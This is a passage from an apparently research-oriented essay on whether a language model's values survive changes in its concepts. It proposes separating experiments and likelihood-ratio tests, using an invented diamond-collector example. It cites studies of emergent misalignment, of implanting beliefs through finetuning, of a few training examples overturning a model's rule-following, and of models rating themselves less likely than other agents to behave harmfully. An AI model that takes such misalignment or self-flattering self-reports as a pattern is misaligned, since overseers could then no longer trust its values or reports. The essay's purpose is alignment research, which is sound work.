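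The researchers compared this with three kinds of finetuning. The first trained the model on answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, trained it on a written account of a character's outlook and then on the character's descriptions of itself. The third produced emergent misalignment. The table shows the probe shift on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

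| Training | Probe shift towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row involves different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. The contrast with ordinary in-character finetuning is large, and it remained when a character model received the same amount of training as the misaligned one.

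The probes might detect how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it. Sturgeon and colleagues also applied them to statements in the user's turn, which the model may treat as somebody else's claims. They got similar results when they repeated the scoring with statements in the model's own turn. The finetuned characters were more likely to defend individual claims with higher probe scores, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

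A value that holds steady under such a prompt hasn't necessarily survived an ontology shift, because the prompt may not have caused one. The same is true when retraining produces only a shallow belief. Researchers can use probes like these to check whether the ontology shifted before they test any value.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. This supports the mechanism-based view's distinction between a character and the model's other representations. It is also compatible with the persona account, which holds that an Assistant playing Darwin is still the Assistant, whereas emergent misalignment changes who the Assistant is. The study can't distinguish between the fragile-values and robust-values views because it measured what the models treated as true, not what happened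 to their values.

### Prompts about the nature of reality

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) changed the context and measured both the models' beliefs about the world and their behaviour. They surveyed eight models on questions such as whether the world is safe and whether nature is conscious. They also recorded how the models handled 300 harmful requests, and tested most of the models on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

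One of their prompts, 171 words long, comes close to a new ontology. It describes mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (the idea that self and world aren't fundamentally separate) and boundless care. It changed the models' answers on more than half of the positions in the larger worldview survey. Among the models with room to improve, it also sharply increased safe responses to harmful requests but barely increased refusals of harmless ones. By contrast, telling a model that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes increased both.

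A supporter of robust values could say that the models' concern about harm survived a new picture of the world. But "boundless care" is itself a value, so the models may have become safer because they were told to care. Testing non-duality and care in separate prompts would distinguish these explanations.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages. Afterwards, the models agreed more with moral relativism and less with mechanistic explanations. Most of the models that had not already been safe nearly all the time also gave more safe responses. The changed worldview may have had little to do with this improvement, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse. Across the identity and contemplative prompts, shifts towards moral relativism correlated with safe responses (0.66), but also with refusals of harmless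 requests (0.53). The researchers call the link between worldview and safety correlational, and say a causal test would have to change a model's worldview while keeping its persona fixed.

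## Designs on which the predictions diverge

Both main camps can explain most of the results so far, partly because neither said in advance how probable each result was. In a *separating design*, two views assign clearly different probabilities to the possible results. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the actual result favours view A over view B:

LR = P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Someone's odds on the two views after seeing a result should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If they considered B four times as probable as A, and the result is 20 times as probable on A as on B, they should now consider A five times as probable as B. Ratios from independent results can be combined by multiplying them or, more conveniently, by adding their natural logarithms. A logarithm of 0 means the result favours neither view, 2.3 corresponds to a ratio of 10, and 4.6 to a ratio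 of 100.

### Five contrasts

Each row of the table compares versions of an experiment that differ in one respect. The predictions are inferences from each view's premises, not statements by its holders. The natural-abstraction column also assumes that a value follows its concept, which the theorem on natural latents does not establish.

| Contrast | Fragile values | Natural abstraction | Co-adaptation | Mechanism-based |
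|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value training continues or stops during the shift | Tracking falls either way; continued training repairs only familiar cases | High either way | High if training continues, much lower if it stops | Depends on whether the training reaches the computation that carries the value |
| Natural or arbitrary valued concept, with equal accuracy beforehand | Falls for both | High for the natural concept, low for the arbitrary one | Similar for both while value training continues | Differs only if the preference reads the concept and not surface cues |
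| Same behaviour, different storage | Falls for both | Similar for both if they share a natural concept | Similar for both while value training continues | Differs as the type of storage predicts |
| Gradual or abrupt shift to the same endpoint | Falls either way | Same at the endpoint | Higher after the gradual shift | Depends on whether the old representation changes or falls out of use |
| Predictive, action-related or reflective concept | Highest for predictive, lowest for reflective | Depends on how natural the concept is, not on its type | Depends on how much value training each concept receives | Depends on how the model stores each value |

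On the co-adaptation view, a value survives because training keeps adjusting the preference as the concept changes, so stopping the rewards should damage the value. On the natural-abstraction view, the concept should survive with or without rewards, because good prediction requires it. On the view that values are fragile, continued rewards should correct the kinds of choice that trainers reward and little else.

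Each arm of this contrast needs a companion copy that reads equally long documents with no new concepts, so that researchers don't attribute losses caused by other training to the shift. Continued rewards could cause the opposite error by accidentally teaching the right answers. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how few examples this takes. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about a charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit favoured the same crew. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. A few choices between diamond and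 silicon carbide in the collector's continued training could decide the result in the same way.

Researchers could compare a natural concept with an arbitrary one using the jeweller who saws each stone in two and polishes each half round or square at random. One collector values gems, and another values a mixed category of gems whose first half is round and pebbles whose first half is square. Each rule covers half of all stones, and a collector can learn either one perfectly. But "gem" is a natural latent because either half is enough to identify a gem, whereas the second half gives no information about the mixed category. If the natural-abstraction view is right, "gem" should reappear in almost any new description of the stones, while only the rewards would lead a model to keep the mixed category. The co-adaptation view predicts that rewards are enough to preserve both.

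The mixed category is harder to learn, so a collector might memorise its cases, even if neither collector makes any mistakes before the shift. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes an experiment in which equal accuracy hid a large difference of this sort. The researchers trained small networks on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, then finetuned them to work out angles between cities, using questions that stayed within the Americas or within the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy was 0.90 when the researchers supplied every city's true coordinates and 0.17 when they supplied none. With shuffled coordinates, the networks still learned the finetuning task but scored only 0.17 on the mixed questions. The experiment tested a skill, not a value, but it shows why researchers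 should measure how natural a concept is as well as how accurately the model applies it.

Only the mechanism-based view predicts that models with the same behaviour will respond differently to the same shift. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came close to producing such a pair of models. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical examples, such as one in which cream cheese is preferred to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

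Those copies had learned different values, however, so a later shift might only expose a difference that was already there. The contrast needs one value stored in two ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter method. It first learns several explicit programs for the same task and confirms by inspection that they differ, then trains networks to implement them. This should work for a simple collector but probably not for honesty, which nobody can write out as a program.

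Yang and Park's results give the mechanism-based view some indirect support. Yang and Park trained a poorly generalising network to imitate the outputs of a good one. Their outputs then matched more often, but the poor network still scored only 0.07 on the mixed questions after finetuning. Training two poor networks to copy the good network's internal representation raised their scores to 0.27 and 0.28.

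Differences in storage may also disappear before the shift begins. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to vanish after later training in reasoning. Baines and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-4-26B. Training on documents about the charter made the model 34 percentage points more likely to follow it after ordinary finetuning, but only 8 points more likely after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Researchers therefore need to check, immediately before the shift, how each model stores the value.

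An experiment comparing gradual and abrupt shifts should give both arms the same documents and rewards. The gradual arm alternates between them in small portions, while the abrupt arm gets all the documents before any of the rewards. Both should finish with the same short block of rewards, so that neither has an advantage from more recent practice. The co-adaptation view predicts that the value will survive better in the gradual arm, because it can adjust after each small change. On the natural-abstraction view, the order should make no difference once both models describe the world equally well.

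But learning the same information in a different order may produce a different ontology. Yang and Park pretrained some networks on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and these networks formed two separate maps. Training them later on the missing relations blurred the maps into each other without merging them, and none of 25 runs generalised beyond the range expected by chance. Researchers should therefore check that the gradual and abrupt arms end up making the same factual predictions and drawing the same distinctions, since otherwise the arms differ in ontology as well as speed.

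The last contrast takes Yudkowsky's gradient, which describes how well concepts match people's, and extends it to how well values survive a shift. The collector could value stones made of carbon (a predictive concept), stones that can cut glass (an action-related one) or stones that are easy to identify (a reflective one). Changing a reflective concept may have wider effects than changing the others, which would exaggerate the gradient. Wu and colleagues, who trained models on first-person reactions, found that the models' new beliefs about themselves persisted at 44–88% of their original strength with no system prompt and with a standard assistant prompt. Models that had learned to consider themselves worthless were less likely to state a need of their own, but those that had learned to consider themselves unlovable showed no clear change in behaviour. A test that detects the effects of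 one reflective concept may therefore miss those of another.

### The diamond case in numbers

Suppose researchers compare continued and stopped value training on the diamond collector. In each test case, the collector chooses one of four objects of equal weight: a diamond, a silicon carbide stone, a lump of graphite or a pebble. The case counts towards referent tracking if it takes the diamond, so random choices would score 25%. The predictions and results in this example are invented.

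With value training continued, the co-adaptation and natural-abstraction views both predict 80% referent tracking. Every possible result is then equally probable on both views, so this arm cannot separate them. With value training stopped, co-adaptation predicts 40% and natural abstraction predicts 75%. If the collector takes the diamond in 45 of 100 independent cases, the log likelihood ratio is

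ln LR = 45 ln(0.40/0.75) + 55 ln(0.60/0.25) ≈ 19.9

in favour of co-adaptation. That is a ratio of more than 400 million to one.

One collector does not justify that much confidence, because all 100 choices come from a single training run, and an accident in that run could affect many of them at once. If the choices are so correlated that they carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, the log likelihood ratio falls to about 2.0, which is a likelihood ratio of about 7. Someone who had considered natural abstraction four times as probable as co-adaptation would then consider co-adaptation a little less than twice as probable as natural abstraction.

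It takes only a weak correlation to do this. For *k* runs with *m* cases each, a standard approximation is

effective number of cases = *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same run. With one run of 100 cases, a correlation of 1/11, or about 0.09, leaves the equivalent of 10 independent cases. The table keeps that correlation and assumes that collectors take the diamond 45% of the time in every design.

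| Design | Effective number of cases | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 100 cases | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 run, 1,000 cases | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 runs, 10 cases each | 55 | 10.9 |
| 10 runs, 100 cases each | 100 | 19.9 |

Testing one collector on ten times as many cases barely increases the log likelihood ratio, while spreading the original 100 cases over ten collectors makes it more than five times as large. Adding independent training runs is therefore more informative than adding test cases.

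Real training runs vary enough for this to be a practical problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that runs of the same recipe with different random seeds varied about twice as much as sampling error on a 1,000-item test would suggest. The seeds set the initial weights of the added matrices and the order of the data. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a measure of stereotyping rose by 0.57, 0.66 and 1.24 percentage points across three seeds, a range larger than the smallest effect. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by resampling their test items, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this shows only how a result would change with different questions, not with another training run.

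Repeating the finetuning may not be enough either, if every run starts from the same pretrained model. Yang and Park pretrained 278 networks that differed only in their seeds. Their final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but their scores on the mixed questions after finetuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When the researchers finetuned seven of the networks fourteen times each, most networks' scores varied far less between runs. Pretraining a large model several times would be extremely expensive. Pythia's developers have repeatedly pretrained models with 160 and 410 million parameters using different seeds, but critics could object that models this small are too weak to test either view.

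The arm with continued training is still worth running because it separates co-adaptation from fragile values. Suppose the fragile-values view predicts diamonds in 35% of cases in both arms. The 45 diamonds in the stopped arm favour co-adaptation by only about 5 to 1, even if all 100 cases are independent. If the collector with continued training takes 78 diamonds in 100 cases, the ratio is about 47 to 1, even if those cases provide only as much information as 10 independent ones.

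The gem handbooks would also need to describe the two kinds of stone without mentioning what collectors do with them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) likewise describes 24 matched sets of documents that state what various authorities reward but leave out how models respond. One version of the handbook could identify the bluish stones as diamonds and the yellowish ones as silicon carbide, and another could reverse the colours. If the collectors' choices reverse with the handbook, neither general damage nor a taste for one colour can explain them.

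### The conditional baseline

The collector might have scored as low as 45% before the shift, so that score alone does not show that the shift damaged the value. The conditional baseline tests for damage by comparing the shifted model's choices with the unshifted model's answers about what it would choose if the new belief were true. If the unshifted collector would take 48 diamonds in the same 100 cases, the shift caused a net loss of 3. If it would take 90, the net loss is 45. The comparison should cover individual cases as well as totals, because gains in some cases can offset losses in others.

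This only works if the model can forecast its own behaviour, and *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models are bad at this. The study measured how often 12 model configurations behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict those rates in different situations. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28).

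The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A collector with the same bias would overstate how faithfully it would keep to diamonds, making the shift look more harmful than it was. Blandfort and Pawar's controls would help here. If other models' answers, or answers about AI agents in general, predict the shifted collector's choices as well as the baseline does, the baseline contains little information about that collector's own values.

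Asking the model to choose while imagining that the belief is true may not show how it would choose if it held the belief. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested a related kind of imagining in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and compared the answers with those from copies that had not seen the applicant's race or gender. Asking GPT-4.1 to decide as if it did not know these facts increased the average difference from the blinded copy's answers from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. Imagining an extra belief may be easier than imagining ignorance, but the remedy that worked in this study was to consult a fresh copy that lacked the information.

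The equivalent here is a fresh copy that reads, as plain fact, that sparkling stones come in two kinds and then faces the actual choice. The prompt-driven model that Sutradhar and Roger trained would go further, because it often treats a claim in its prompt as its own knowledge, inventing supporting details and dismissing the true account as outdated. But its beliefs are weaker than separately finetuned ones, and the training that made it accept such claims may have changed its values. A more basic problem is that the more completely a copy adopts the new concepts from its prompt, the less it can serve as an unshifted baseline. It makes sense to use both the question and the fresh copy, and to trust the baseline most where they agree.

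Training might improve the forecasts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and the skill carried over to judging whether a hint had changed their answer. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that finetuning a model on its own record also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, so researchers would have to measure the collector's choices again after any such training.

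### Preferences that change without new concepts

A model may revise its preferences by reflecting on them alone. Philosophers call the endpoint of this process reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the process as revising principles and judgments about cases until they no longer conflict. New concepts can prompt such reflection, so an experiment also needs an arm in which the model reflects on its values for the same amount of time but receives no new information.

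Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a collector tracks diamonds in 90% of cases before it reflects or learns the new concepts. A copy that only reflects scores 80%, a copy that only learns the new concepts scores 75%, and a copy that does both scores 45%. Adding the separate losses of 10 and 15 points would predict a score of 65% for the last copy, so the remaining 20 points come from reflecting on the new concepts. Researchers should also read the reasoning of the copy that only reflects where they can, because reasoning about whether all sparkling stones are alike may change its ontology even though it wasn't taught the new concepts.

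There is good evidence that reasoning alone changes preferences. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a test in which language models often violated the axioms of rational choice, but did so much less when they reasoned for longer. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) measured a simpler kind of consistency. It used "ladders" of seven versions of an outcome, each better than the last, and had models choose between each version and an unrelated outcome. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

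One ladder of outcomes starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the same person feeling happier than ever before. In MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, an illustrated summary from the same laboratory, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared these outcomes with saving an alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose the person's happiness when it rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the second-highest step to the highest.

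Across 100 ladders and 30 comparison outcomes, the models kept the whole ladder in order 59.5% of the time on average. With reasoning, the figure rose from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the full GPT-5.4, but fell from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The models with reasoning also received slightly different instructions, so reasoning may not explain all of these changes.

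The test is strict, because a single small dip fails the whole ladder. If the six steps failed equally often and independently, the average pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about one step in twelve failed. That average rises to 62.8% without the pretrained model that had no finetuning, which passed 10.1% of the time. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Their preferences are therefore far from random, but many are unstable enough that the instability could be mistaken for the effect of a shift.

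Researchers should therefore check that a value is stable before trying to disturb it. They could offer the collector seven diamonds of increasing size, each against the same amount of silver, and repeat the choices with different wording. They would exclude collectors that score below a minimum set in advance. After the shift, a loss would count only if it exceeded the variation among unshifted copies. The format of the questions should stay the same throughout, since Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, report that forcing a model to pick one of two options mixes its preferences with other influences. An option to express no preference would also help identify a collector that has stopped caring.

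Stability also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models kept ladders about life and species in order 68% of the time, but ladders about personal freedom only 38% of the time. These categories contained four and three ladders, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, an experiment that compares values of different types needs a baseline for each type of concept, measured before the shift. Otherwise, a value attached to a reflective concept that was less stable to begin with could appear to confirm the extended version of Yudkowsky's gradient even if the shift had no effect.

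### Closing the escapes in advance

Each camp can defend its view against an unwelcome result with an explanation that sounds reasonable and may be true. The table lists the most likely explanations and, for each, the commitment that would prevent a camp from using it, provided that the camps make the commitment before anyone sees the data.

| Escape | Who could use it | Advance commitment |
|---|---|---|
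| "The model was too weak" or "too narrow" | Fragile values, natural abstraction | Name the models that count, and predict the trend as capability grows |
| "The shift was too small" | Fragile values | Set the scores for using the new concepts that count as a shift |
| "That concept was never natural" | Natural abstraction | Measure mediation and redundancy before the shift, and set a threshold |
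| "The shift changed the predictions behind the concept" | Natural abstraction | List the predictions that must stay the same, and test them |
| "The model never had the intended value" | Any robust-values view | Fix the intended referent and a minimum conditional baseline |
| "The change was too abrupt" or "the rewards were too sparse" | Co-adaptation | Fix the pace of the shift and the schedule of rewards |
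| "A different mechanism carried the value" | Mechanism-based | Identify the mechanism by intervention, and publish the prediction |
| "The training damaged the model" | Any robust-values view | Agree on the control arms and the largest acceptable loss of general ability |

The hardest objection to rule out concerns the capability of the model tested, because both main camps can use it to dismiss a result. Testing a series of increasingly capable models would help, since the two camps expect opposite trends in how much harm a shift of a given size does. If one camp believes that no existing model is suitable, it is better to find out before the experiment, because the result could not count as evidence against that camp.

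A camp might also refuse to name a number to avoid risk, but it would then lose support to a rival whose prediction was close to the result. If the cases in the diamond example are independent, the co-adaptation prediction of 40% gives exactly 45 diamonds out of 100 a probability of 4.8%. A forecast of equal probability for every total from 0 to 100 gives it 1.0%, so the likelihood ratio favors co-adaptation by nearly 5 to 1. A confident prediction of 75% would have done far worse, giving 45 diamonds a probability of about one in nine billion. A camp that is unsure should therefore spread its probability over a range instead of naming a single figure.

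### A precedent in consciousness research

Neuroscientists have already tried this kind of agreement, which they call an adversarial collaboration. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested the two theories with help from their leading supporters. Global neuronal workspace theory explains consciousness as the broadcasting of information across the brain, especially from the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory explains it as a network's ability to influence itself, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain.

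Supporters of each theory and a neutral group agreed in advance on the predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how much each prediction mattered to its theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), four months before the team announced any results. By then, neutral researchers had recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures.

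Each theory passed some tests and failed others, and the researchers declined to name a winner. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but the researchers did not find one, although the same region responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers found only brief synchronisation.

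The agreement still left theorists ways to explain away a failed prediction. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could keep the mathematical core of a theory and change only which brain areas it applies to. A supporter of natural abstractions could similarly keep the theorem and decide that "honesty" was never a natural concept, so each camp should state which claim it would give up after a failure. Supporters of integrated information theory could also blame sparse measurement, because one analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The main measure of synchronisation supported neither theory, but an exploratory measure fitted workspace theory. An ontology-shift experiment could limit such disputes by fixing the main analysis and the minimum number of training runs in advance.

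The collaboration left the camps' argument unresolved and started new ones. According to The New York Times (2025), the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper and has his own theory, objected that the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter in which 124 experts called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Joel Snyder, another critic, argued that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

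Snyder's objection applies to the five contrasts. A high tracking score with value training stopped would favour natural abstraction over co-adaptation, but a collector that stores its value as an explicit principle might score equally well. Every view that could explain a result needs a registered prediction, including views the experiment was not designed to test. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes instead from the dispute that the measurements are a deeper problem than the theories. The same could be true of referent tracking, since a single score can hide several values.

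A second consciousness project, INTREPID, deals with some of these problems. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) explains that the project registers a prediction from each of its three theories for every experiment, with a level of confidence. If a theory needs extra assumptions to make a prediction, that prediction can be given low confidence, so its failure counts only slightly against the theory. The project will combine the results using a method from *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023), which scores rival theories on a common scale of evidence.

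*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* notes that each experiment in its project is most informative about the theory it was designed to test. The same is true of the experiments here. For example, comparing natural with arbitrary concepts mainly tests the natural-abstraction view, and comparing gradual with abrupt shifts mainly tests co-adaptation. Researchers should therefore wait for all five results before ranking the views.

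*Methodological issues in consciousness research* criticises such projects because they take years, cost a great deal and cover only a few theories at a time. It adds that scientists normally revise a theory after a bad result instead of abandoning it. Cost matters less in experiments on ontology shifts, since finetuning a small model many times is much cheaper than scanning hundreds of brains, but the point about revision applies in full. Supporters of both consciousness theories have stayed with the method, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe their next joint tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who praised the 2025 study, told The New York Times that the most one can hope for is to change other people's minds. Those people can judge a result only if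 the camps publish their commitments before the experiment.
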